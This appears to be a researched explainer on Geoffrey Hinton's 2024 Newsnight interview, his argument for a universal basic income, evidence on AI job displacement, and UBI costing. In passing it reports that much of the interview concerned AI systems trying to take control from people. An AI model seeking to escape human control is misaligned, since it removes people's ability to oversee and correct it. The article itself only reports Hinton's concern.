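# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2024 Newsnight interview and his case for a universal basic income

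## What Hinton told Newsnight, and his argument for a basic income

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. In May 2024 he told *Newsnight*, a BBC television news programme, that he was very worried about AI taking over routine jobs. He also said he had advised people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, that a universal basic income was a good idea.

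A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same amount from the state to every individual, whatever their means and whether or not they work. Most existing benefits, by contrast, depend on a test of income, health or job-seeking. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton recommends UBI as AI takes jobs*, an article from the Philippine news site Inquirer, uses a narrower definition that covers only adult citizens, which would exclude children and foreign residents. HRreview, a British trade magazine for personnel managers, described the payment as a "fixed salary", which is slightly misleading because nobody has to do anything to earn it.

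### Hinton before the interview

A neural network is a mathematical model loosely patterned on the brain. It consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. After it produces an answer to an example, a training program measures the error and works backwards through the connections to find how a small change in each strength would reduce it. The program makes those changes and repeats the process with the next example. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised this procedure, called back-propagation, in a 1986 paper in *Nature*. Given part of a family tree, their network could work out relationships that nobody had stated.

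Learning from examples matters for the argument about jobs because few people could write exact rules for answering a customer's complaint or summarising a contract, but office workers have produced plenty of examples of both.

For decades most AI researchers thought the approach a dead end. It was vindicated in 2012, when AlexNet, a network that Hinton built with two of his students, far outperformed its rivals in a yearly image-recognition contest (New Statesman, 2023). Google then bought the three men's company for $44 million, and Hinton spent a decade there while keeping his post at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". He won the Nobel Prize in Physics five months after he spoke to *Newsnight*, which prompted Confino's (2024) article *Nobel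 laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*.

Hinton resigned from Google on 31 March 2023 and announced it at the start of May. He told the BBC that he could now "speak freely" about the dangers of AI. He had no particular quarrel with Google, which he thought was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism.

At that point he had little to propose. "I'm not a policy guy," he told the *Guardian* that month (quoted in Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, *Fortune*). He wished he had a remedy as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon, but he could not see one. A year later, he recommended a universal basic income on *Newsnight*.

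The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because in 2023 Hinton was talking mainly about machines escaping human control, and UBI is his answer to a different problem. He had also already made parts of the economic argument. In the same *Guardian* interview he called himself a socialist, objected to private ownership of "the means of computation", and noted that the law obliges Google to serve its shareholders rather than everybody. In February 2024 he gave Oxford's Romanes Lecture, and Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, reported his prediction that job losses would probably be huge, though nobody could say how huge.

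### The broadcast

The interview almost certainly aired on Friday 17 May 2024. The timestamp encoded in the address of *Newsnight*'s X post about it is about 22:52 London time that day. *Newsnight* then started at 22:30, so it would still have been on air. The newsletter writer polymathmind linked to the post the following week in *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*. Mezha.Media (2024), a Ukrainian technology site, reported the story on 20 May.

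The BBC journalist Faisal Islam conducted the interview. *Newsnight* posted a nine-minute version on YouTube on 9 October 2024, the day after the Nobel announcement. The Japanese blogger ouchaku (2024) published a software-generated transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton : 大多数の AI 専門家は AI が人間の知性を超えると予想している*. The transcript contains errors (Hinton appears as "Inton"), but its wording on jobs and basic income matches polymathmind's quotations from May almost exactly.

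Most of the nine-minute interview was about military AI and the chance that AI systems will try to take control from people. More than halfway through, Islam turned to jobs and money, asking what sort of society Hinton saw evolving and which jobs would be left. Hinton's reply and the follow-up questions lasted about a minute and a half.

### The argument

Set out in order, it has five steps:

1. AI will take over many mundane jobs.
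2. Productivity will rise a great deal, and wealth with it. Hinton said this "should be a good thing", and that if everyone shared the wealth equally it "would be great".
3. They will not share it equally. "In the systems we live in", the rich will get the new wealth and the people who lose their jobs will not.
4. The wider gap between rich and poor will be very bad for society, and it will improve the chances of right-wing populists at elections.
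5. The state should therefore pay everyone a basic income.

The "therefore" linking Hinton's argument to a UBI is a reconstruction, because his argument ended with his point about populists. Islam brought up UBI by asking whether the effects might be so profound that politicians would have to rethink benefits and inequality. Hinton replied that he certainly believed in a UBI, but immediately added that it would not be enough, because many people get their self-respect from their work.

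Hinton's whole case for a UBI depends on his claim that the rich will get the new wealth. He grants that automation makes a country richer, and he says outright that this would be good if the wealth were split equally. So job losses alone give him no reason for a new payment. If the gains reached displaced workers through cheaper goods, better-paid new work, or existing taxes and benefits, his case would fail even if millions of mundane jobs disappeared. Much of his worry about inequality would remain if far fewer jobs went than he expects but the owners of AI companies still collected nearly all the gains.

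This is also the claim furthest from his own field. Hinton has the expertise to judge whether a neural network can do a call-centre worker's job, but who keeps the savings depends on ownership, wages, competition and tax law, and he offered no evidence on air about any of them. His remark about Google's shareholders suggests he thinks companies that own the machines will owe the proceeds to their investors. polymathmind drew some of the missing support from *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that automation and computers helped to destroy good jobs for Americans without a college degree, whose real earnings have fallen since 1980. That makes the pattern believable, but AI threatens office work rather than assembly-line work and may not repeat it.

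The words "in the systems we live in" make the claim conditional, since governments can change tax and benefit systems. TechSpot, a technology news site, wrote that the money would go to the already rich "without government intervention", which seems a fair reading.

The link between the fourth step and the fifth is weaker than it looks. By Hinton's account, a basic income keeps people from starving and lets them pay the rent. That relieves poverty, but his worry about populists concerned the gap between rich and poor. A UBI narrows that gap only if the rich pay for most of it, and he did not say on air who would pay.

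The argument holds even if total employment does not fall. It requires only displacement, meaning the loss of particular jobs or tasks to a machine. A paralegal who ends up in worse-paid work has lost out even if the country has as many jobs as before. Whether AI will also cause lasting unemployment is a separate dispute. LeCun, for one, has said that the losses will not be permanent.

The economic case also doesn't require AI to be smarter than people, so a reader who thinks superhuman AI is fantasy can still accept every step of it. Hinton expects AI to become smarter than people, but he described the chatbots that first alarmed him as "like a not very good expert at more or less everything", and that may be enough for a good deal of routine work. On *Newsnight* he made the point only about autonomous lethal weapons, saying that their danger did not depend on AI outsmarting us. The extension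 to employment comes from polymathmind, who argued that AI which is "just smart enough" could displace millions of workers. This seems right to the extent that an employer choosing between a clerk and a machine considers whether the work is acceptable and what it costs.

### Which jobs go, and why plumbing stays

Hinton did not list the jobs he counted as mundane. In June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he said he expected AI to replace everyone in "mundane intellectual labour" and named call-centre workers and paralegals as the most at risk, according to CP24's *‘Godfather of AI’ says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025).

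On *Newsnight*, Hinton came closest to listing the jobs at risk when Islam asked what a young person should study. He said he did not know, because "a lot of mid-level intellectual jobs are going to disappear". That category is broader than "mundane jobs", since plenty of mid-level work involves judgement as well as routine. Hinton used both phrases without distinguishing between them, so anyone testing his forecast has to decide which he meant.

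Hinton's best bet for a safe job was plumbing. AI systems "aren't yet very good at physical manipulation", he said, and would probably master it last. He expected plumbers to be safe for "quite a long time". He acknowledged that driving had been automated more slowly than expected. He thought journalism might last a little longer than other desk jobs, but that AI would be pretty good at it quite soon, and probably at interviewing too.

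So he was ranking jobs by how hard they are for machines to do, whereas careers advisers have traditionally ranked them by years of education. This is advice for an individual, because if large numbers of displaced office workers retrained as plumbers, they would presumably drive down plumbers' earnings.

### The advice to Downing Street

Islam remarked that Britain tends to let the economy decide the winners and losers. Hinton answered, "Yes, actually, I was consulted by people in Downing Street," and said he had advised them that universal basic income "was a good idea". He did not name anyone, give a date, or mention a sum, a timetable or any particular scheme.

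Reporters and headline writers went further than Hinton had. IBTimes UK's headline, *'AI Godfather' Says AI Will 'Take Lots Of Mundane Jobs'*, continued that he "Urges UK To Adopt" a UBI. The article also quoted him as "apprehensive", though he had said "very worried". HRreview wrote that he had called for the government to introduce a UBI, and the Inquirer wrote that he had told the BBC the United Kingdom would need one. TechSpot replaced the people in Downing Street with "the UK government" and wrote that he "has advised" them, which could suggest that the consultation was recent. Hinton did not say whether it was.

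None of this is a wild distortion, since someone who tells the prime minister's staff that a policy is a good idea presumably wants them to consider it. But giving a favourable opinion when asked is weaker than publicly urging a country to adopt the policy.

There seems to be no published record of the consultation, so the only evidence for it is Hinton's own account. It may have happened in the spring of 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took up AI safety, but that is a guess based on timing. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the official statement on a meeting of 24 May that year, lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Hinton. He was in London within the week and would have been easy to invite, since the *New Statesman*'s interviewer met him at his house near Hampstead on 30 May. Informal conversations with advisers often leave no public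 record, so the lack of one is little reason to doubt him.

A spokesperson for Sunak's Conservative government responded in May 2024, a few weeks before it lost office, that there were "no plans to introduce a universal basic income", HRreview reported. Lord Stockwood, an investment minister in the Labour government that followed, later told the *Financial Times* that ministers and officials were discussing a basic income for workers in industries that AI is likely to wipe out, according to *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*.

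## Whether AI will cause lasting unemployment

Arguments about AI and work tend to mix up three claims: that some jobs will disappear, that total employment will fall and stay down, and that the owners of the machines will keep the gains. Hinton's case for a basic income depends only on the first and third. But in September 2025 he went further, telling the *Financial Times* that AI would "create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", as Ma (2025) recalled in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*. His critics mostly attack the forecast of massive unemployment.

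### The argument from history

Machines have been destroying jobs for more than two centuries, and so far new kinds of work have always made up for the losses. A May 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gives American figures. In 1900 farms employed 11.1 million people out of a labour force of 27.6 million. By 1980 they employed 3.4 million out of 99.3 million. Factory jobs peaked at 19.4 million in 1979. Over the next forty years manufacturing output rose by 98% while factory jobs fell by 34%, to 12.8 million, and service work grew in their place.

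Machines sometimes increase employment in the trade they transform. According to the essay, England had 7,900 cotton spinners and weavers when Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery arrived, and 320,000 people making cotton textiles 27 years later, because cloth had become so cheap that people bought far more of it.

The essay's best point is that nobody in 1979 could have named the service jobs that would replace factory work, so our failure to name the jobs that will follow AI is poor evidence that there won't be any.

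Total employment doesn't measure what happens to the particular people who lose their jobs. If a steelworker never works again and someone else becomes a nurse, the total is unchanged. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real earnings fell for Americans without a college degree over roughly the same decades. So the manufacturing example is good evidence against lasting unemployment, but it does little to answer Hinton's worry about who gains. The essay also concedes that AI could be the exception.

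### LeCun's objection, and the economists he recommends

LeCun objects that Hinton is the wrong person to ask about jobs. In April 2026 he wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "knows absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to the labour market, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). Amodei has said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. LeCun told readers not to listen to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, Hinton or himself on the subject either. On 20 April LeCun (2026) wrote of Hinton, "I love Geoff. But he understands even less than Dario". He recommended the economists Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

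The objection has some merit, because someone can understand what a neural network can do without knowing whether customers will buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, or where a redundant clerk will find work. But LeCun doesn't follow his own advice. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and saw "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technologies. He also argued that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains. That is a reason to expect slow change, which gives people time to adjust, but large job losses could still come later.

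The economists on his list disagree with one another too. Acemoglu expects very little from AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites his forecast that over the next ten years AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), and contrasts it with Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within five years. If Acemoglu is right, the next decade will bring neither mass unemployment nor the large rise in wealth that Hinton wants to share out. Brynjolfsson's work leaves more room for a large effect. He and his co-authors have argued that a major new technology barely shows up in the statistics at first, while firms spend money reorganising around it, and pays off later.

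These economists also don't promise that everyone will benefit. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* that digital technology would make society richer but could still leave many people behind. Someone who reads the economists LeCun recommends will probably doubt Hinton's view on lasting unemployment but partly agree with him about inequality.

### Why Hinton thinks AI is different

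Hinton addressed the argument from history in a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), where he agreed that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. But he thinks AI is more like the machines that replaced muscle. Nobody can make a living digging ditches by hand now because machines dig them so much better, and he expects AI to replace people in routine thinking too. If AI can do all of that work, he asked, "then what new jobs is it going to create?"

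When machines replaced muscle, people could move into work that needed routine thinking. If AI takes that work too, people can still do highly skilled thinking, manual work, and jobs where customers want a human being, which together are still a great deal of work. Starbucks is pulling back from automation because customers missed the personal touch, according to the Hoover essay, and Hinton himself expects plumbers to be safe for a long time. So for now his comparison supports the narrower conclusion that many office workers will have to move into jobs that they didn't train for and that may pay less. Lasting unemployment would follow only if machines took the remaining work too, or if displaced people couldn't do it. Hinton thinks machines will eventually be better than us at everything, and history would be little guide to that world. He thinks this will happen perhaps within ten to twenty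 years, but calls the date a guess.

### How much more will people buy?

Hinton's most useful example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts it and she checks it, which takes five minutes. She can do the work of five people, so Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people in her job.

That follows only if the number of letters stays the same. In general, to find employment after automation, take the old level, multiply it by the growth in demand and divide by the growth in output per worker:

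| Case | Output per worker | Amount demanded | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint letters, same number as before | ×5 | ×1 | down 80% |
| Demand doubles | ×5 | ×2 | down 60% |
| Demand rises fivefold | ×5 | ×5 | no change |
| US manufacturing over the forty years from 1979 | ×3 | ×1.98 | down 34% |

Hinton accepts that greater efficiency doesn't always destroy jobs. He said that if doctors became five times as efficient, people would happily take five times as much health care for the same money, and no doctor would need to lose a job. Economists call such demand elastic, meaning that people buy more than twice as much when the price halves. He added, "But most jobs, I think, are not like that."

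Hinton offered no evidence for "most", and there may not be much. In Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, said that economists know little about which jobs face elastic demand, and called this one of the big open questions in economics. His example of elastic demand is the car industry, which took on more workers after the assembly line because ordinary people could now afford a car. Answering complaint letters is close to the opposite extreme, since the health service doesn't sell its replies and nobody will complain more just because replies have become cheaper to write.

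Each row of the table covers a single line of work, so the table doesn't show where the saved wages go. A health service that saves four-fifths of its letter-writing wages can hire nurses with the money, or taxpayers can keep it and spend it on something else. Weak demand for letters therefore explains why people lose letter-writing jobs, but Hinton's case for lasting unemployment still depends on his other claim, that AI will do the new jobs too.

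### The argument from investment

Since late 2025 Hinton has also based his argument on how much technology companies are spending. When Bloomberg asked him in October 2025 whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he believed it couldn't: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor". Ma reported that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon expected to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in a year. Hinton made the same case when he returned to *Newsnight* in January 2026. According to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said subscription fees could never recoup an investment of around $1 trillion, so the companies would have to sell tools that replace workers.

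This is decent evidence of what investors hope for, but investors are often wrong. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, cites an HSBC estimate that OpenAI will not make a profit before 2030. A tool can also be worth buying without putting anyone out of work. A hospital might pay for AI because it lets each radiologist read more scans, and still employ them all. Hinton also sees that the bet is partly self-defeating, since workers who lose their wages stop buying things.

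The argument seems stronger on who gets the gains. A company that replaces an employee with a cheaper AI subscription saves the difference, and its owners keep that saving until competition forces prices down or staff bargain for a share.

### Hinton's forecasting record

Hinton's best-known forecast about jobs was wrong. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists (2026)*, he called this "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings led to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted images, whereas most radiologists also do other work, such as discussing treatment with patients.

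Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, and said that regulators had approved around a hundred systems to do so. On *Newsnight* in January, he had said his timing was off by a factor of two or perhaps three, which would move his predicted date to between 2026 and 2031. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know for sure.

The correction is generous, but Hinton may be repeating the mistake with call centres. In the same interview he said that demand for them was "not so elastic" and that AI would replace everyone who works in them. The interviewer said that, according to people who build AI for customer service, the software handles password resets while staff have longer and more valuable conversations with customers. If that is typical, Hinton has again judged an occupation by its most routine task.

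His forecast for 2026 has been more accurate, partly because it was mostly about what AI would be able to do. He told CNN in December 2025 that AI would gain the ability to replace "many other jobs" besides those in call centres, as Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* even better. He also said that within a few years AI would be able to do software tasks that take a month of human labour, and that very few people would then be needed for such projects. AI's capabilities have certainly moved in that direction. Klein Teeselink, who builds software for his research, said in May 2026 that he no longer writes any code and only checks it. Yet the Hoover essay cites a count of more than 67,000 openings for software engineers that spring, about double the low of mid-2023. Vacancies don't measure employment, but employers still appear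 to need software engineers.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, was much harsher. On a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026, he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He was mainly criticizing Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe, but *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he also worried about young people skipping college because they expect AI to take their jobs. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

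That answer is reasonable for catastrophe but not for employment, where Hinton has made specific predictions and got at least one badly wrong. But "all" is plainly an exaggeration. His record suggests he is a good judge of what machines will be able to do, but a much poorer judge of how soon they will be able to do it and how employers will respond. He partly admits this. In November 2025 he told US senator Bernie Sanders that new jobs would not come close to matching the ones lost, but also that forecasting AI was like driving in fog, with a year or two visible and nothing ten years out.

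### What has happened to jobs so far

The largest US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

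They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which leaves the exposed group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

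Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* suggests remote work as a rival explanation for a similar drop in junior hiring across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

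The Danish evidence fits Hinton's view less well. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, office clerks and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after the tools arrived. Two years on, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Most users had spent the time they saved on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in America, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

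If AI were displacing young workers, the losses would probably appear first at the firms using it. But comparing those firms with others would miss an effect that hit every firm at once, such as a general reluctance to hire juniors whom AI might soon make unnecessary. The records also end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots for drafting and questions, so they provide little evidence about the more independent systems of 2026.

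By contrast, Klein Teeselink's British study, which covers 2021 to 2025, found that more and less exposed firms followed similar trends until ChatGPT appeared. After that, the more exposed firms hired fewer people, paid less and cut junior posts in particular, according to a summary of Teeselink (2025), *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*. Klein Teeselink thinks the British result may only reflect firms that are holding off hiring because they don't know whether they will need the staff. He and Daniel Carey also looked at job advertisements in 39 countries and found that they fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, as King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reported.

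Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies themselves blamed on AI. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared this total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Wilkins (2026) noted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the layoff figure for October was only about 1,200. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better than admitting that business is bad. It could equally be too low, because it leaves out graduates whom nobody hires, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that most of the adjustment happens through hiring. The construction jobs do little for a redundant graphic designer, and many will presumably end once the data centres are built.

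Together, this evidence makes some displacement of young office workers likely, but there is still no evidence of lasting unemployment. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the US unemployment rate was 4.3% in April 2026, and a few decades ago economists considered any rate between 4% and 5% full employment. A low rate in 2026 can't show that Hinton is wrong about the 2030s, but it means that anyone who expects mass unemployment is relying on a forecast.

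The studies offer only hints about whether owners are getting the gains. The Danish chatbot users reported being more productive but were paid no more, which is what Hinton would expect. But Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts later than 2022, so they could not check whether the money went to shareholders, customers or nobody. In Britain the losses were concentrated in well-paid occupations, while low-paid jobs fared much the same whether or not they were exposed to AI. That could narrow the gap between high and low wages, even if the gap between wage earners and shareholders grows.

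## Whether a basic income is the right remedy

If Hinton is right that the rich will get most of the wealth AI creates, anyone who dislikes this has a reason to want the state to redistribute some of it. But a government could do that through higher unemployment benefits, retraining, free services or shares in the companies that profit, and on *Newsnight* Hinton gave no reason for preferring equal cash payments. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that when another interviewer asked him how to spread AI's productivity gains evenly, he gave a one-word answer, "Socialism", which would cover almost any of these policies.

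### The case for paying everyone

With a UBI, nobody has to decide who lost out because of AI. American unemployment insurance depends on a record of previous work, so it can miss young people and the long-term unemployed. The economist Ioana Marinescu makes this point to Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, and adds that nobody knows how many people AI will put out of work or for how long. Payroll evidence supports her point, since American firms have mostly been hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. A UBI would reach a graduate who was never hired and so has no redundancy letter to show an official, as well as a paralegal who has moved into worse-paid work and so doesn't count as unemployed.

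Means-tested benefits also shrink as people earn more. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, falls by 55p for each extra pound earned above a threshold, according to *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025), an explainer from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, objects that such payments start when life goes wrong and shrink as it improves. A UBI wouldn't shrink as earnings rise, but the IFS points out that the taxes needed to fund it would undo the improvement in work incentives. The better argument for a UBI is therefore about whom it reaches.

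### The alternatives

The case for targeting is that people's needs differ. A flat payment that suits a healthy adult may be far too small for someone with a disability, and the IFS expects a UBI to be much less generous to groups that the present system favours. If AI displaces only some young office workers, paying every adult is also a roundabout way to help them.

Retraining would keep people in work only if there were jobs for them to move into. Someone who expects AI to displace workers without causing lasting unemployment therefore has more reason than Hinton to favour retraining.

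Giving citizens shares would address the cause of Hinton's complaint, because he expects the owners of the machines to keep the gains. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes Le Grand's proposal for "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen an equity stake. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wants every citizen to have property rights over the machines and receive a "universal basic dividend", according to Common Wealth, a Canadian campaign group. Such payments would rise with profits, and a government would probably find it harder to take back property than to cut a benefit.

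The difficulty is making the payment large enough. Alaska's dividend, the best-known payment of this kind, is generally around $1,500 a year. At a 4% return, each adult would need a stake of about £200,000 to draw £8,000 a year, and the state would first have to buy, tax or seize the shares. But a UBI without any change in ownership leaves the companies as powerful as before. White (2025) supports a UBI in *From innovation to inequality* but also says that policy must deal with who owns and regulates the technology firms.

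Sam Altman, who helped finance an American trial of cash payments, said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 that the future might need "universal basic compute" rather than a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future OpenAI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. People who needed money for rent would have to sell their share, so for them it would amount to a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of computing. Altman later told another podcaster that he was still "kind of excited" about the cash version.

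### What it would cost

polymathmind offered a quick sum as a reason for doubt. A payment of £1,600 a month is £19,200 a year, and 28 million British households would receive about £538 billion between them. For comparison, the furlough scheme that paid the wages of 11.7 million jobs during the pandemic cost £70 billion in total.

The £1,600 comes from a proposed trial in Jarrow and East Finchley. polymathmind wrote as if the trial had taken place, but Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a plan in a newspaper column. A payment to each household is not a UBI, since a couple would double their money by living apart. Bourne priced the same amount for every adult at about £1 trillion a year. Scrapping working-age benefits, the state pension and the income-tax allowance would still leave £600 billion unfunded.

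The £538 billion is a gross cost, the total the scheme pays out. It exaggerates the burden because most recipients also pay tax. If the state gives someone £8,000 and raises her taxes by £8,000, nobody is richer or poorer, yet the gross cost rises by £8,000. The net cost subtracts the extra tax recipients pay and the benefits the scheme replaces.

Widerquist and Arndt calculated both figures in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (2023), using survey data on British families for 2019–20. Their scheme pays £8,040 a year to each adult and £4,020 for each child, and it taxes other income at 50% for people who gain overall. If we ignore existing taxes and benefits, a single person with no earnings gains £8,040. Someone who earns £10,000 pays £5,000 in tax and gains £3,040, and someone who earns about £16,080 breaks even.

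| What the calculation counts | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Everything the scheme pays out (gross cost) | £472 billion |
| After subtracting the tax that recipients pay towards their own UBI | £139 billion |
| After also replacing existing benefits, with no loss to the poorest fifth (net cost) | £45 billion |

The net cost is about 2% of national income. In return, the share of families below the official poverty line falls from 17.9% to 5.0%.

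An average family would receive £17,166 under this scheme, so its gross cost is similar to that in the household sum, and £538 billion is a poor guide to what it would take from taxpayers. But the same reasoning doesn't work for Bourne's version. At a 50% tax rate, an adult with a UBI of £19,200 would not break even until she earned £38,400. Most British adults earn less than that, so a minority would have to fund net payments to most of the country.

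A UBI with a low net cost can still require high taxes. Widerquist and Arndt did not estimate how many people would work less if they lost half of each extra pound they earned. Under their scheme, a person living alone would still be below the poverty line of £10,774. The IFS calls even a low UBI "colossally expensive". Paying about £400 a month to working-age adults alone would cost more than £200 billion a year, more than the NHS budget, though the IFS accepts that much of the money would go to the same people who paid it in tax. For Scotland, the Economics Observatory put the gross cost of a UBI at means-tested benefit levels at £27 billion a year. Dropping the standard means-tested benefits, child benefit, the basic state pension and the tax allowance would reduce that to roughly £8 billion.

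The comparison with public services also depends on how cost is measured. In 2017 Portes and colleagues claimed that free services could be worth about ten times as much to poor people as a UBI of equal cost. Widerquist and Arndt reply that this comparison used the gross cost, which overstates the cost of a UBI by three to ten times. If so, services would be worth between one and about three times as much as a UBI. Services may still be better value, but people who lose their jobs also need cash for rent, which a service such as free bus travel doesn't provide.

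### Who would pay if wages fell

The £45 billion figure holds only if people are still earning. If a single person loses a £10,000 job, the net payment to him rises from £3,040 to £8,040. Someone who loses a £40,000 job stops contributing and becomes a recipient. If millions of people lost their jobs, the net cost would rise towards the gross cost and income-tax receipts would fall. polymathmind called this a "double whammy". Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that AI could cut tax revenue and raise welfare costs at the same time, according to IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026).

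The government would then have to tax profits and capital more heavily, because the income would be there. Hinton agrees. In an August 2025 talk that Common Wealth recorded, he said the money should come "from somehow taxing the AIs that do their jobs".

The "somehow" is a hard problem for Britain, because its workers may lose their wages to companies that book their profits elsewhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a government that relies on its shrinking income-tax base and finds that its public finances settle at a low level. In the model, adding a digital levy and a withholding tax, both designed to tax AI profits before they leave the country, pays for the safety net. An ordinary corporation tax would probably not be enough, because companies can move profits and intellectual property across borders, as Faivre and Cen argue in work that *Economic Governance of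 Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites.

A UBI makes most sense in the future Hinton expects. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls it expensive and possibly harmful to productivity and labour supply, but says some form of it may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work. It suggests tying the payment to total output or capital, so it would grow with the economy.

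Taxing AI could also slow displacement, which a UBI would not do by itself. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why with a model of firms that sell to each other's workers. Suppose a firm saves £20,000 a year by replacing a worker, who then spends £30,000 less. If 100 firms share the lost sales equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only £300, so it goes ahead even though the firms together are £10,000 worse off.

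In the model, each firm automates up to the point where s − ℓ/N = kα. Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending lost, N is the number of firms, and kα is the cost of automating one more task, which rises with the share α already automated. A UBI adds the same amount to everybody's spending whether or not they have a job. It doesn't change any term in the equation, so firms automate as much as before. A tax on automation does change the result, and so does wage insurance, which reduces ℓ by replacing part of a displaced worker's pay. Marinescu also expects taxes on the businesses that benefit from AI to slow its adoption, which would give workers more time to find other jobs.

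### Self-respect

Hinton raised a different objection himself. A UBI would cover food and rent, he said on *Newsnight*, but it "doesn't solve the self-respect problem".

On 19 August 2025, Hinton again argued that a universal basic income "will be necessary", at an online event that Common Wealth Canada held with UBI Works, a group that campaigns for a basic income. The event notice, Common Wealth Canada's *Will AI cause massive job losses?* (2025), quoted his words from *Newsnight*. Less than three weeks later, *Fortune* reported that he had "dismissed" Altman's proposal for a basic income. An updated version of that story, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026), quotes him as telling the *Financial Times* that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity".

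Hinton doesn't seem to have changed his mind. He said in 2024 that a payment can be necessary to keep people housed and still do nothing for their dignity. The words Ma quotes don't show that he "dismissed" a UBI. If anything, he has become firmer in his support, since he used to call it "a good idea" and now calls it necessary.

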